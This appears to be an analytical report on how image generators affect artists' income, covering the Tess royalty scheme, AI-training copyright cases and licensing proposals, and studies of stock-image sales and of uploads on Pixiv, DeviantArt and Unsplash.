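Tess.Design was an opt-in scheme that Kapwing launched in May 2024 and closed in January 2026. Each artist supplied a set of pictures, which Kapwing used to adapt Stable Diffusion, an existing image generator, to that artist's style. Subscribers could choose a named artist's style, and the artist received half of the revenue from its use.

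Kapwing's *Learnings from Paying Artists Royalties for AI-Generated Art* reports that Tess earned $12,172 from 142 customers in twenty months. If all of that had counted towards royalties, the artists' half would have been $6,086, or about $164 for each of the 37 who took part. Kapwing had already paid $18,000 in advances, offering founding artists between $300 and $4,000 each. No artist earned more in royalties than their advance, so in practice the artists' income from Tess came from Kapwing's own budget.

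Kapwing also struggled to recruit artists. It approached 11 illustration agencies, and none agreed. Of 325 individual artists, 6.5% joined and 22.4% refused outright. Some objected to AI on principle ("There is no such thing as ethical AI, full stop"), some thought easy imitation would devalue their style, and some feared other artists' anger. Several who joined hoped to pass on repetitive jobs such as gift tags and wine labels so they could spend more time on other projects. That makes sense for illustrators with plenty of other work, but many depend on routine jobs for their income.

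Experiments described in Emory University's *AI Art* had suggested demand for such a service. People were willing to pay more for an AI image when they knew that the artist would be compensated, and they preferred a payment for each use to a flat fee. Few people seem to have acted on these preferences when Tess offered the service, although a small start-up with little publicity is a weak test. Kapwing came close to signing a large American media company as a client, but the company's lawyers stopped the deal, even though the generator was licensed, because the courts had not settled how copyright applies to AI.

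### How the payouts compare with a commission

The table shows how much of each kind of payment an illustrator would need to replace a $500 commission lost to an image generator.

| Payment | Amount | Needed to replace $500 |
|---|---|---|
| One picture in Shutterstock's fund, PhotographyTalk's average | $0.0078 | About 64,000 pictures |
| One ordinary sale on Adobe Stock | $0.99 | 505 sales |
| Adobe's 2023 bonus to one forum member | $65 | About 8 years of bonuses |
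| Smallest Tess advance | $300 | Two advances |

Adobe's *Royalty rates for content* lists a royalty of $0.99 for a picture sold on a ten-image monthly plan. That equals the training payment for about 127 pictures in Shutterstock's fund.

Training payments could still matter to a photographer with 100,000 files, who would get about $780 at the same rate. Illustrators and painters work too slowly to build catalogues that large. A painter who has never uploaded her work to a stock marketplace gets nothing from any of the three funds, even if developers have copied photographs of her paintings from the web.

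### How the law affects what developers will pay

A developer has little reason to pay more for a licence than it expects to lose by training without one. That loss is roughly the chance of losing in court multiplied by the damages, plus legal costs. In the US, artists who registered a picture with the Copyright Office in time can claim statutory damages, which normally start at $750 a work and can reach $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. A developer that sees a 10% chance of losing would therefore pay up to $75 for a registered picture to avoid the minimum damages alone.

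An artist who did not register her copyright in time can claim only her actual loss and any profit the developer made from the infringement. If a court measured her loss by the going rate for training data, she might recover less than a cent. Low licence fees would then lead to low damages, which would give developers no reason to offer higher fees.

The chance of losing depends mostly on fair use, the American rule that allows some copying without permission. Judges consider the purpose of the copying, the nature of the original work, how much the copier took, and the effect on the original's market. In June 2025, two judges in California applied these tests to chatbots trained on books. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup ruled that training on books was fair use and that Anthropic could scan printed books it had bought. Two days later, in *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria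 ruled for Meta on much narrower grounds.

An appeals court ruled on 29 September 2026 that ROSS Intelligence's use of summaries from Westlaw, a legal database, to train a competing search tool was not fair use. The Rio Times reports in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026) that the court distinguished the tool from generative AI, so the ruling helps artists less than it might seem to.

If other courts follow Alsup, a company could legally train on a book for the price of one copy. It could pay close to nothing to train on a picture that anyone can view free online, although judges may not treat copying from the open web as equivalent to buying a book.

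In *Bartz*, Judge Alsup ruled that training on books was lawful but that downloading them from pirate sites to build a permanent library was not. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the case over the pirated books, and the court gave final approval in July 2026. The settlement covers roughly 480,000 books at about $3,000 each, which is more than 380,000 times PhotographyTalk's average for a picture in Shutterstock's fund.

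The Anthropic settlement is a poor guide to what artists could charge for training data, because it compensates for past piracy and doesn't license future training. It covers only listed books that met registration conditions, so illustrators could benefit only if they held rights in one of those books. It does show how strongly liability affects price, since Anthropic owed nothing for training on the books but $3,000 per book for how it had obtained its copies.

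### Market dilution as a legal harm

In fair use cases, courts have usually asked whether the copy takes the place of the original, as an unauthorised print of a painting would. AI images seldom reproduce a particular drawing, but they compete with drawings because they are cheap and plentiful.

In a May 2025 report on generative AI training, the US Copyright Office argued that competition from AI output should also count as market harm. It interpreted the law as covering any effect on the market for a work, and warned that the speed and scale of AI output could dilute the market for works of the same kind. Dilution in this sense includes lost commissions as well as lower royalties per picture. The Office also counted lost licence fees where a market for training licences exists or is likely to develop. It acknowledged that the dilution argument was new, and its view does not bind judges.

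In *Kadrey*, Chhabria accepted the dilution argument. He expected AI books to do little harm to famous authors, whose readers look for them by name, but thought they could hurt sales of ordinary romance and spy novels and keep new writers from getting established. In illustration, the equivalent would be well-known book illustrators keeping their clients while newcomers can't find the beer label and album cover work they need to get started. Chhabria said that training without permission would be unlawful in many circumstances. Meta won because the thirteen authors who sued had presented almost no evidence that AI books were diluting the market for theirs.

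Alsup had rejected the same argument, comparing it to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write well would produce more competing books. He held that copyright is not meant to protect authors from competition. Other critics point out that nobody owns a style or a genre. If lawful new pictures count as harm to old ones, a copyright owner could use the law against competitors who copied none of her work.

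An individual illustrator would also struggle to show that the copying of her work caused her losses, because a generator trained without her pictures would flood her market just as thoroughly. This problem is smaller in a class action, where the comparison is with a generator trained on none of the class's pictures. Developers have the burden of proving fair use, but after *Kadrey* an artist would be unwise to rely on that. She would need records showing that her sales or commissions fell in the kinds of work that generators do well, compared with the kinds they do badly.

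Both California judges refused to count lost fees for training licences as market harm. Chhabria called the argument circular, because an owner loses a fee only if the law already entitles her to one. The judge who first heard the ROSS case, however, did count harm to a potential market for training data. If his view prevails, artists could cite the contributor funds in court as evidence that such a market exists, though the funds are also evidence that it pays little.

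### Lawsuits against image-generator companies

Apollo's *Why is the world's largest image library partnering with OpenAI?* counts more than 100 cases against AI developers in the US. The most important for illustrators is *Andersen v. Stability AI*, which the artists Sarah Andersen, Kelly McKernan and Karla Ortiz filed in January 2023 against the makers of Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, and the art site DeviantArt. In August 2024 the judge allowed the main copyright claims to go ahead. No US court appears to have decided yet whether training an image generator on artists' pictures is fair use.

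Disney and Universal sued Midjourney in June 2025, and Warner Bros. Discovery followed in September. Their complaints include generated pictures of characters such as Darth Vader, the Minions and Batman, so the studios can point to copying in the images themselves, which most illustrators can't do. A victory for the studios might not bring artists any money, because Midjourney could block the characters or pay the studios for a licence, and the people who drew the characters usually did so as employees or sold their rights.

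Getty sued Stability AI in London as well as in the US. During the London trial in 2025, it dropped its central claim because it could not show that the training had taken place in the UK. In November the High Court rejected its remaining copyright claim, holding that the generator does not store copies of the pictures it learned from. Getty won a limited trademark point about its watermark and got permission to appeal. It said it had spent millions of pounds pursuing a single company, which it still had to pursue elsewhere, and asked governments for stronger transparency rules. A freelance illustrator who suspects that a developer used her work could not afford even a small fraction of that.

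### Opt-in rules, collective licences and levies

**Opt-in licensing** would require developers to get permission before training. UK law is already close to this on paper, because its exception for analysing copyright works by computer covers only non-commercial research. In December 2024 the government said it preferred to let developers train on any work whose owner had not opted out. It abandoned that preference in March 2026, which Apollo attributes in large part to lobbying by musicians, artists and publishers. The government has not chosen a replacement, so the existing law stands.

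The main objection to an opt-in rule is that developers can train in another country, as the Getty case showed. For the rule to work, the UK would have to regulate generators sold there, wherever they were trained. Even then, a right to refuse would give one illustrator little bargaining power, since a developer can usually do without her work.

The EU allows commercial training unless the owner has reserved her rights, and for work online she must do so in a form that software can read. An illustrator can do this on her own website, but it is harder on a client's website or a fan's repost. Kneschke, the photographer who analysed Shutterstock's payments, sued LAION, the non-profit that compiled the image links and captions used to train Stable Diffusion. Courts in Hamburg ruled against him in 2024 and again on appeal in December 2025.

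The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to respect copyright holders' opt-outs and publish a summary of their training data. In August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties. The summaries describe sources broadly, so an artist may learn that a developer used a particular website but not whether it used her pictures.

Collective licensing would let a collecting society negotiate for many artists and divide the proceeds. The UK's Copyright Licensing Agency collects fees for photocopying and passes some of the money to artists through another collecting society, DACS. In 2025 the agency announced that it was developing a licence for AI training. Several Nordic countries use extended collective licences, which also cover artists who haven't joined the society unless they opt out. The EU allows its members to use such licences but does not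 require them to. The US Copyright Office preferred to let voluntary licensing develop first and to consider extended licences only where voluntary licensing failed.

A developer who expects to win on fair use, or who trains abroad, has no need to buy the licence. Even if developers did buy it, each artist would receive little. If a British society collected £30 million a year for 60,000 artists, each would receive £500 before costs, about the price of one routine drawing. The society would also license the work of artists who object to AI altogether, like many of those Kapwing approached, unless they noticed in time to opt out.

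**A levy** would take a percentage of AI companies' revenue regardless of what they had trained on. Most EU countries already charge a similar levy on copying devices and blank media to compensate artists for private copying. The legal scholar Martin Senftleben has proposed a levy on the output of generative AI systems, so artists wouldn't need to prove that a developer had used their pictures. This avoids the problem of proof that defeated Getty's main claim in London, and companies couldn't avoid the levy by training in another country.

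Neither the UK nor the EU has adopted such a levy. In a non-binding resolution in March 2026, the European Parliament called for creators to receive fair payment for training, but it rejected a general licence in return for a flat fee. It shared the main objection to a levy, which is that companies would in effect buy the right to use everyone's work, including the work of artists who would have refused.

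How much each artist receives from a levy depends on its rate and on how many people share the money. A 5% levy on Firefly's revenue of about $300 million would raise $15 million a year, or $150 each for 100,000 artists, which is less than half a day's pay at the median UK rate. The same $15 million could fund 1,000 grants of $15,000, enough for some artists to turn down other jobs for several months. But a committee would have to choose the recipients, and most of the artists whose pictures trained the generator would get nothing.

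## Sales on a stock-image marketplace that admitted AI images

In December 2022 a large stock marketplace announced that it would let contributors sell AI images if they labelled them. The rule took effect six months later, and Goldberg and Lam used it to measure what happened to sellers of non-AI images. They don't name the marketplace, but its terms are close to Adobe Stock's. Both pay a contributor about $1 when a buyer uses a picture from a ten-image monthly plan.

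Because of copyright concerns, the marketplace did not let contributors use AI generators for pictures of real brands or pictures meant for news. Goldberg and Lam use the branded pictures as the comparison group in a difference-in-differences analysis.

The paper treats each search keyword as a small market. A buyer who types "road rage" sees pictures that compete with one another, and only 8% of the pictures in the sample appear under more than one keyword. The data cover 1,841 keywords, about 3.3 million images and 62,000 sellers. For 395 of the keywords, such as Starbucks and Tesla, the results are mostly branded pictures. The sellers include both photographers and illustrators, and the paper does not report separate results for each.

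### Changes in sellers, images and sales

The table gives the changes from the seventh month after the announcement, relative to branded keywords. "Human" images are those made without an AI generator, including photographs. The last column comes from a revised version of the study, summarised in Kellogg School of Management's *Generative AI & Creative Goods* (2026).

| | 2025 introduction | Calculated from the 2025 tables | 2026 revision |
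|---|---|---|---|
| New images | +78% | +119% | +136% |
| Active sellers | +88% | +89% | +47% |
| New human images | no percentage | −20% | −15% |
| Active human sellers | −23% | −22% | −29% |
| Total sales | +39% | +48% | +82% |
| Sales of human images | no percentage | −32% | −28% |

The first two columns differ because Goldberg and Lam estimated these effects on a logarithmic scale, where a coefficient is not a percentage. The coefficient for new images is 0.786, which converts to:

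e^0.786 − 1 = 1.19, an increase of 119%

The introduction reports it as 78% and makes the same error with total sales, although it converts the figure for sellers correctly. The uncorrected numbers have been repeated elsewhere, including in Stanford's own account of the research (Waikar (2025), in *When AI-Generated Art Enters the Market, Consumers Win — and Artists Lose*). The introduction also puts the increase at about 4,900 images a month, but the paper's estimate of 53 extra images per keyword implies about 76,000 across the unbranded keywords.

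By either column's estimate, total sales grew and human sellers lost around three sales in ten. Some of that loss could reflect people uploading fewer pictures, so Goldberg and Lam also measured the share of new human pictures that sold, which fell by 5.6 percentage points. Before the change, 24% of new pictures on the unbranded keywords sold, so the share dropped to about 18%. Since the human pictures hadn't become less appealing by the paper's measure, buyers most likely chose AI images instead.

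Many human sellers stopped uploading before the marketplace officially admitted AI images. In the six months between the announcement and the start of the new rule, the number of active human sellers was down 16% and their new images were down 14%, apparently because sellers expected to be crowded out. One contributor asked on a forum how anyone could compete with people who generate a hundred images at a time. Sales were down 13% in those six months and 32% afterwards, so most of the lost sales came once AI images were competing for buyers.

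### What a contributor earns from a sale

At the marketplace's 33% royalty, a picture from a ten-image plan earns its contributor $1 for each month a buyer uses it. An illustrator who uploaded 100 new drawings before the marketplace admitted AI images could expect about 24 of them to sell, and afterwards about 18. Goldberg and Lam think most pictures that sell are sold only once, because buyers prefer pictures nobody else has used. If each drawing that sells has one buyer for one month, the batch earns $18 instead of $24. If the buyers use the drawings for a year, it earns $216 instead of $288.

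Neither amount pays for the time it takes to make 100 drawings. Stock royalties suit an illustrator who already has pictures to sell, such as unused sketches or old work she still owns, so losing a quarter of that income will rarely stop her from working. The loss is more serious for contributors who make stock pictures full time and depend on selling thousands of them.

The same royalty can pay much more per hour to someone using an image generator. If an image takes a minute to make and sells as often as a drawing, 100 images earn $18 for less than two hours' work, even if every buyer cancels after a month. That would explain why so many new sellers arrived.

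### Niche subjects and pictures of people

Goldberg and Lam split the keyword markets at the median size of 374 pictures. The number of new images rose by 163% in the smaller markets and by 85% in the larger ones.

After the marketplace admitted AI images, total sales rose by 63% in the smaller markets and 35% in the larger ones. This suggests that some subjects had few pictures because the pictures cost too much to make for the sales they brought, not because hardly anyone wanted them. At $1 a sale, an illustrator has no reason to spend a day on a subject that five people a year search for, but someone with a generator can illustrate it in a minute.

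The paper's tables imply that people still made roughly a third of new pictures in the smaller markets and two-fifths in the larger ones, which doesn't support the introduction's description of niche markets as shifting almost completely to AI. Human output fell by 13% in the smaller markets and 25% in the larger ones, and human sales fell by 23% and 38%, respectively. The niches therefore shifted furthest toward AI because so many AI images came in. Human sellers lost more in large markets, where they already had many competitors.

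The chance that a new human-made picture would sell fell by seven percentage points in the smaller, niche markets and by four in the larger ones. According to the Kellogg School of Management summary, human sellers have been moving into niches while AI images bunch together, so competition in the niches may increase.

Pictures of people attracted more AI images than other subjects did. New images rose by 145% on keywords that mostly return such pictures and by 87% on other keywords. One reason may be that a generator saves more money on pictures of people, since photographers have to hire models. Yet a slightly smaller share of human sellers left these markets, 20% compared with 24% elsewhere.

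Goldberg and Lam suggest that legal permission explains the difference. The marketplace requires a signed release from any person shown in a picture, and a generated face might resemble someone who hasn't signed one. A photographer with a release can therefore offer buyers a legally safer picture. This advantage is limited, because human sales fell by nearly a third in both groups. It also does little for illustrators who draw invented characters, since they have no models to sign releases.

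### How reliable the estimates are

Before the change, about 82% of new pictures in the branded comparison group sold, compared with 24% of those on the unbranded keywords. The two groups still followed similar trends in the year before the announcement, but demand for news pictures could have changed later for reasons unrelated to AI. Sellers or buyers may also have moved between the groups. If human sellers switched to branded pictures, for instance, the comparison group would have grown and the losses elsewhere would look too large.

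As a check, Goldberg and Lam repeated the analysis giving more weight to branded keywords whose pictures looked least like those in the affected market. The estimated fall in human images shrank from 20% to 13%, and in human sellers from 22% to 17%. Some of the original estimate may therefore reflect movement between the groups, but most of it remains.

**The measure of sales.** Goldberg and Lam could see only whether a picture had ever sold, and 73% never had. Repeat sales don't appear in the data, so the study can't show whether older pictures still earn their makers regular royalties. The researchers assumed that each sale happened in the month when the picture went online, which affects the results. They also tried spreading sales over later months, based on how long pictures usually took to sell. In other versions of the analysis, they matched each unbranded keyword with a branded one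 of similar size and sales, and used a statistical method designed for counts.

| Version of the analysis | Total sales | Sales of human images |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | +48% | −32% |
| Sales spread over later months | +13% | −34% |
| Similar keywords matched | +26% | −38% |
| Method for counts | +46% | −41% |
| 2026 revision | +82% | −28% |

The loss to human sellers is between 28% and 41% in every version, while the growth in total sales ranges from 13% to 82%. The evidence for substitution is therefore much firmer than the evidence on how much the market grew.

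A rough estimate from the paper's figures is that about half of AI sales replaced human ones and half added to total sales. Human sellers lost about 3.5 sales per keyword each month while total sales rose by 3.4, which implies about 6.9 AI sales. The margins of error are wide, and comparing raw counts is less convincing when the two groups start from such different levels of sales.

Some customers may have left the marketplace to generate their own pictures, but the data cannot identify them. Goldberg and Lam think few did, since total sales grew. However, image generators were already publicly available when the marketplace made its announcement. Their departure would have reduced sales mainly on the unbranded keywords, because anyone could generate a tennis ball, while a magazine that needed a real Starbucks shop still had to license a photograph. It might account for part of the early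 fall.

Goldberg told Waikar that the good sellers stayed and the bad ones left. The evidence is a score that uses a picture's appearance and tags to predict how likely it would have been to sell before AI images arrived. The average score of new human-made pictures rose very little, by about 0.1 from 49.3 out of 100. Pictures that resemble those that sold in the past also score higher, so the score could easily undervalue an illustrator with an unusual style.

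Human sales also became concentrated among fewer sellers, which Goldberg and Lam take as a sign that some of the sellers who left had held a large share of their markets. Not everyone who disappeared from the count of human sellers stopped earning, and some may have switched to AI image generators.

Sellers might also have passed off AI images as human work, but they had little reason to. Both kinds of picture earn the same royalty, and the marketplace suspends people who do this and removes all their pictures. Any unlabelled AI images would count as human in the data and hide part of the loss.

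The marketplace's fixed, uniform price makes the effect easier to measure, but it makes the results less applicable to commissions, where fees can fall too.

**Variety.** The paper's tables show that new images resembled those from before the change 2.8% to 3.5% less, depending on the measure. The researchers calculated this by converting each image into a list of numbers describing its content. The introduction reports a gain in variety of 28% to 35%, apparently because of a misplaced decimal point. A separate measure of how widely the images in a month differ from one another rose by about 6%, but it fell for human images alone. The revision is less favourable to AI images. According to the Kellogg School of Management summary, they are heavily concentrated in similar content, which may limit their value to the market.

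The data on the marketplace run into 2024, about eighteen months after the announcement. Since then, generators have improved a great deal, and the number of AI images on sale has grown many times over.

### The AI share of Adobe Stock

Robert Kneschke, the photographer who estimated Shutterstock's payments to contributors, counted 8.5 million AI images on Adobe Stock in May 2023, or 2.5% of the library, according to PetaPixel's *Almost Half of the Images on Adobe Stock Are AI-Generated*. By April 2025 there were 313 million, along with 342 million images made without a generator, so AI images were 48% of the library. Adobe disputes that share, but its statement to PetaPixel did not include a different figure.

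Kneschke's figures imply that the library held about 330 million human-made pictures in 2023. That number grew by only around 10 million in two years, while the number of AI images grew by more than 300 million. The estimate is rough, and deletions by contributors would lower it, but human uploads seem to have slowed far more than on the marketplace that Goldberg and Lam studied.

Human contributors also had to wait behind the new AI images for approval. Adobe accepted more than 29 million AI images a month in early 2025, and the wait grew from a few days to more than two months in some cases. Reviewers began rejecting many more pictures for being too similar to others in the collection. One contributor complained that their acceptance rate had dropped from 95% to 20% or less.

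In a May notice to contributors, Adobe (2025) introduced a weekly limit on submissions and a cap on the number of pictures awaiting review. Contributors who reach either have to wait before uploading more. The limits vary by contributor. A volunteer in Adobe Community's *Approval rate* (2026) quoted Adobe's explanation that they depend on an account's performance and history and are partly a response to the rise in AI submissions.

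Few illustrators draw enough to reach a weekly upload limit. Contributors on the forum reported uploading four or five pictures a day, and one vector illustrator had 70 accepted and one rejected soon after the limit took effect. Newcomers were less happy, because a limit based on past sales favours established sellers. One new contributor reported six sales from 306 accepted images, which at $0.99 each would be about $6.

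The limits appear to have slowed the growth in AI images without stopping it. In Adobe Community's *Decrease in weekly limits and asset uploads* (2025), a forum volunteer put the number of AI images at nearly 400 million by October 2025. Compared with Kneschke's count for April, that suggests growth of about 14 million a month, half the rate at the start of the year. The volunteer also said that buyers had complained about sifting through many poor and nearly identical pictures. Adobe still admits AI images, but its *Generative AI photo submission guidelines* (2026), updated in September, require contributors to mark them.

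### Revenue at stock companies, and a comparison with books

Goldberg and Lam found rising sales on one marketplace up to 2024, but the companies' more recent results are worse. In Adobe's *Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), Shantanu Narayen, who was then running the company, valued its declining stock business at about $450 million. Adobe did not give a rate of decline, but Narayen said that the company's recurring revenue, which grew by 10.9%, would have grown by about 11.2% without the stock business. Those figures imply that the stock business shrank by about 4% in a year, though because of rounding the fall could be anywhere from zero to about 9%.

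Even if revenue had stayed level, the average picture would now earn much less. Annual revenue of $450 million spread over the 655 million pictures Kneschke counted is 69 cents a picture, which gives a royalty of 23 cents at a 33% rate. Over the 340 million pictures in the library in 2023, the same revenue would have produced a royalty of 44 cents. These figures are approximate because the business also sells video and the dates don't match exactly. If total revenue is falling and AI images account for some of the sales, human contributors are left with less.

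Shutterstock's revenue fell by a third in the third quarter of 2026, partly because its data-licensing revenue collapsed. The rest of its revenue fell by about 18%, close to the 19% drop in paid downloads. Since Adobe and Shutterstock are both shrinking, buyers are more likely to be leaving stock pictures altogether than switching to a rival.

*The Silent Collapse*, an article on the website of CEPIC, a trade body for picture agencies, estimates that the industry could lose between $232 million and $698 million a year. This projection multiplies the size of the market by an assumed 5% to 15% loss of demand, so it cannot show how much demand AI images have actually displaced.

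Researchers have measured revenue per title more directly for books. In *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran AI-detection software on the full text of 14,419 self-published novels and other genre fiction sold on Amazon, and matched the books to daily sales. Books with more than a quarter of their text detected as AI made up 20% of titles and earned 11% of revenue. Between early 2023 and early 2026, the number of titles selling in a quarter grew 19-fold and revenue grew 9-fold, but both started near zero because the sample contains only books published since 2023. A fairer test compares revenue from each book's pre-orders and first 90 days on sale. Between books released in 2023 and those released in 2025, this revenue per title that sold at least one copy fell in six of eight genres, and in seven of eight for books with no detected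 AI text. The study has no AI-free comparison group like the branded pictures, so other changes in the book market could explain part of the fall. Still, the dilution argument fits the one genre where revenue per book with no detected AI text rose, by 35%. That genre was fantasy, supernatural and horror fiction, which AI text reached latest and least.

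## What happened on art-sharing sites when image generators arrived

Artists post pictures for free on sites such as Pixiv and DeviantArt to attract paying customers. AI images can cost an artist money there even if no client chooses a generator over her, because the images take up viewers' time. Economists have found that people posted less on Pixiv, DeviantArt and the photography site Unsplash after AI images or AI training arrived. Artists on Pixiv were losing viewers, while on the other two sites the main reason seems to have been anger or worry about AI companies using their work.

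### How attention becomes income

Pixiv users can bookmark pictures they like, which saves them to their collections. Bookmarks also help other people find a picture, because the site's popularity labels depend on them. Some of those viewers go on to buy a subscription, request a drawing or buy a book.

Suppose an illustrator receives 10,000 bookmarks a month, and one in 500 leads to a new subscriber, for 20 new subscribers a month. If each stays for ten months, she has 200 at any time, and at 450 yen each they bring in 90,000 yen a month. If her bookmarks then fall by 30%, she gains only 14 subscribers a month. Over the next ten months her total falls to 140 and her monthly income to 63,000 yen. After six months she still has 164 subscribers, so her income at that point would reflect only part of the loss.

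The example assumes that the viewers she loses were as likely to subscribe as the ones she keeps. If casual viewers leave before committed fans do, her income will fall by a smaller percentage than her bookmarks.

Most illustrators on Pixiv don't depend on income from paid pages. Kim and colleagues found that only 2.3% of illustrators linked to such pages in more than half of their posts, compared with 9.4% of comic artists. Many of the other illustrators probably use the site for a hobby or as a portfolio, so averages across all illustrators are a poor guide to what happened to those who make a living from drawing.

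### Pixiv after NovelAI

NovelAI launched its image generator on 3 October 2022. By November, 22% of new illustrations on Pixiv were AI images, compared with 4% of new comics. Kim and colleagues use this gap in a difference-in-differences analysis that compares about 675,000 illustrators, the affected group, with 60,000 comic artists. All of them had posted before the launch, and the data cover April 2021 to March 2023.

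Fewer than 0.5% of these established artists went on to post mainly AI images, though the data don't show who used a generator only for a first sketch. Most of the AI images came from newcomers. About 23,000 new illustrator accounts posted mostly AI images, averaging 15 posts a month each, roughly ten times as many as an established illustrator.

The table shows how uploads by established illustrators changed relative to those of comic artists.

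| Illustrators | Change in uploads |
|---|---|
| All | −10.1% |
| Those who mostly linked to paid pages | −14.3% |
| Those who did not | −9.4% |
| Top 1% by earlier output | About −15% |
| Other illustrators in the top half | About −7% to −10% |
| Bottom half | About +7% |

The top 1% of illustrators had been posting more than 12 pictures a month, while the median illustrator posted one. Kim and colleagues suggest that generators may have helped occasional artists with sketches or details, which would explain the rise in the bottom half, but they call this speculative.

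The 14.3% figure compares illustrators who linked to paid pages with comic artists who did the same. The study's estimates imply that those comic artists had started posting about 12% more than other comic artists, while posting by illustrators with paid pages held up slightly better than posting by other illustrators. The analysis assumes that illustrators with paid pages would have seen the same rise as comic artists with paid pages if NovelAI had not arrived. That is plausible, but Japan's large conventions for self-published work were also recovering from the pandemic, which may have given people selling comics an extra reason to post.

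**Bookmarks.** Bookmarks fell by more than uploads did. After the launch, bookmarks per illustration dropped by 28.5% to 32.4% relative to comics, depending on how the researchers adjusted for the age of each post. The method compares each picture with its own earlier record, so the estimate covers only pictures uploaded before the launch. New pictures may have done better or worse, and they matter more to an artist trying to attract subscribers because posts collect nearly half of their bookmarks in the first month.

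The two groups had also diverged in the two months before NovelAI arrived, which Kim and colleagues attribute to an unusually large convention in August 2022. Midjourney and Stable Diffusion had come out that summer, so NovelAI may not have caused all of the later decline.

Viewers on Pixiv bookmarked AI images, though somewhat less often than other pictures. Among pictures up to three months old from established accounts, AI illustrations received an average of 63 bookmarks a month, compared with 75 for the others.

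Most posts on Pixiv are fan art of existing characters, and some series attracted far more AI images than others. The video game Genshin Impact drew a great many, while the manga series Detective Conan drew almost none. Kim and colleagues divided each series' monthly number of new AI illustrations by its monthly number of illustrations before the launch, then checked whether artists did worse where this ratio was higher.

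If a series that used to receive 1,000 illustrations a month now also receives 500 AI images, the study's estimates imply that bookmarks for its illustrations would end up about 45% lower than in a series with no AI images, and uploads about 7% lower. The bookmark result is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the upload result falls short of the usual standard for statistical significance.

The 15% of illustrators whose usual series had attracted the most AI images increased the number of series they drew each month by 0.06 on average, equivalent to about one in seventeen of them adding a series. This could be a sensible hedge, but an artist who built her following on one game can't assume that those fans will subscribe to see something else.

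Illustrators who relied on the descriptive tags most common on AI images also started to use them less, from about 20% of their tags to about 18%. They may have dropped the tags without drawing anything different. Some decline was also likely anyway, because Kim and colleagues identified the most exposed illustrators by the tags they had used before the launch, and people selected for an unusually high figure tend to move back towards the average. The small rise in these tags among all the other illustrators fits that explanation.

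### How much the Pixiv study can prove about income

Uploads are a poor measure of income. An illustrator may post less because she is discouraged or because a publisher has hired her for three months. Kim and colleagues could not see subscriptions, paid requests or earnings from other sites. The fall in bookmarks is better evidence of financial harm, because fewer viewers mean fewer potential customers however busy the artist is.

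The comparison with comic artists probably understates the harm to illustrators, because illustrations made up more than 40% of the posts of about a fifth of the comic artists, so they faced competition from AI images too. If some viewers switched from illustrations to comics, that would push the estimate toward overstating the harm.

The study also does not account for artists who gave up entirely, because it drops each artist from its monthly records after her last upload. If an illustrator who used to post three pictures a month stopped for good in November 2022, the study does not count the following months as zeros. If more illustrators than comic artists gave up, the true fall in uploads was greater than 10.1%.

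Kim and colleagues also observed only six months after the launch, stopping at March 2023 because Pixiv changed its rules on AI images that May. Generators have since become much better at keeping a character consistent across pictures, so researchers starting a study today could no longer assume that comic artists were largely safe.

### Withdrawing work in protest

DeviantArt, one of the oldest and largest art-sharing sites, launched its own generator, DreamUp, on 11 November 2022. The site also made every member's art available as training data by default. Many artists protested, and some deleted their accounts or stopped posting. DeviantArt reversed the default two days later.

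*Hiding From Generative AI* (Lin, 2024) compared 4,388 digital artists with 559 makers of jewellery, dolls and other crafts, who were less threatened by image generators. None of them used AI, and all had work featured in DeviantArt's daily showcase before 2021. By the end of 2023, digital artists were posting 21% fewer works a month relative to the craft makers. Other versions of the analysis estimated a fall of between 10% and 19%.

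The craft makers posted slightly more after the launch, which may make the estimate too large. But Lin collected the data after some artists had deleted their accounts, so the data miss part of the withdrawal.

Digital artists who also had professional Instagram accounts cut their posts on DeviantArt by about 24%, while their posts on Instagram did not change significantly. They were apparently still making pictures but keeping some off DeviantArt. Lin also found that works posted on both sites did as well on Instagram as before, relative to works posted only there, so artists were not holding back their best pictures from DeviantArt.

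Peukert, Abeillon and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Behavior and AI Training Data*, studied a simpler case on Unsplash, where contributors let anyone use their pictures for free. In August 2020, the site released data on 25,000 nature pictures that anyone could use to develop commercial AI. Contributors could not opt out and received no payment. The release covered the first 25,000 suitable pictures that the site's database returned, in no set order, so inclusion was partly a matter of chance.

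The researchers compared 8,298 contributors whose pictures were in the release with 3,754 whose pictures had met the same criteria but were left out. Those in the first group had been uploading about 2.9 pictures a month and cut this by 1.1, or 38%. Contributors with one picture in the release cut their uploads by 22%, and those with several by 45%. By May 2023, about 4.5% of the affected contributors had deleted their accounts, compared with 3.8% of the others. As on DeviantArt, a smaller group with Instagram accounts posted there as often as before.

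Contributors who seemed to make money from photography cut their uploads most. Those who advertised themselves as available for hire uploaded about 1.6 fewer pictures a month, compared with 0.7 fewer for the rest. After August 2022, as image generators became widely known, the gap between affected and unaffected contributors grew from about a third of earlier uploads to about half.

This comparison is not a fully random experiment, because pictures were chosen at random and contributors with more suitable pictures were more likely to have one chosen. The affected group had therefore been uploading about three times as much as the comparison group. If busy contributors tend to slow down eventually, some of the fall would have happened anyway. The difference between the two groups had been stable for 18 months before the release, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

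### Telling protest from lost demand

| | Pixiv | DeviantArt | Unsplash |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changed | Another company launched a generator | The site launched a generator and used members' art as training data by default | The site released members' pictures for AI training |
| Fall in uploads | 10.1% | 21% | 38% |
| Attention per work | Bookmarks fell 28.5% to 32.4% | No clear change | No estimate |
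| Posts on Instagram | No estimate | No clear change | No change |

The upload percentages are not directly comparable because the DeviantArt study covers only artists the site had featured, the Unsplash study covers contributors whose pictures its editors had selected, and the Pixiv study covers nearly everyone who posted. On Pixiv, the most productive illustrators cut back more than the average.

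The initial fall on Unsplash was a response to the use of contributors' work, or to what they feared it would lead to, rather than to lost demand. In 2020 no widely available generator could produce a convincing photograph, and contributors had no sales on the site to lose because the pictures were free.

The main evidence that artists on DeviantArt were protesting, rather than responding to lost attention, is that views and downloads per work did not clearly fall. Most artists there also began to complain only when they learned about the site's default setting for AI training, although Midjourney and Stable Diffusion had been available for months. The evidence on attention is imprecise, however. For favourites, which are similar to bookmarks, Lin's main estimate is consistent with anything from a fall of about a fifth to a rise of about a tenth. That range excludes a loss as large as the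 one on Pixiv, but not a smaller one. A second method found a significant drop in favourites, which Lin attributes to a small number of extremely popular works.

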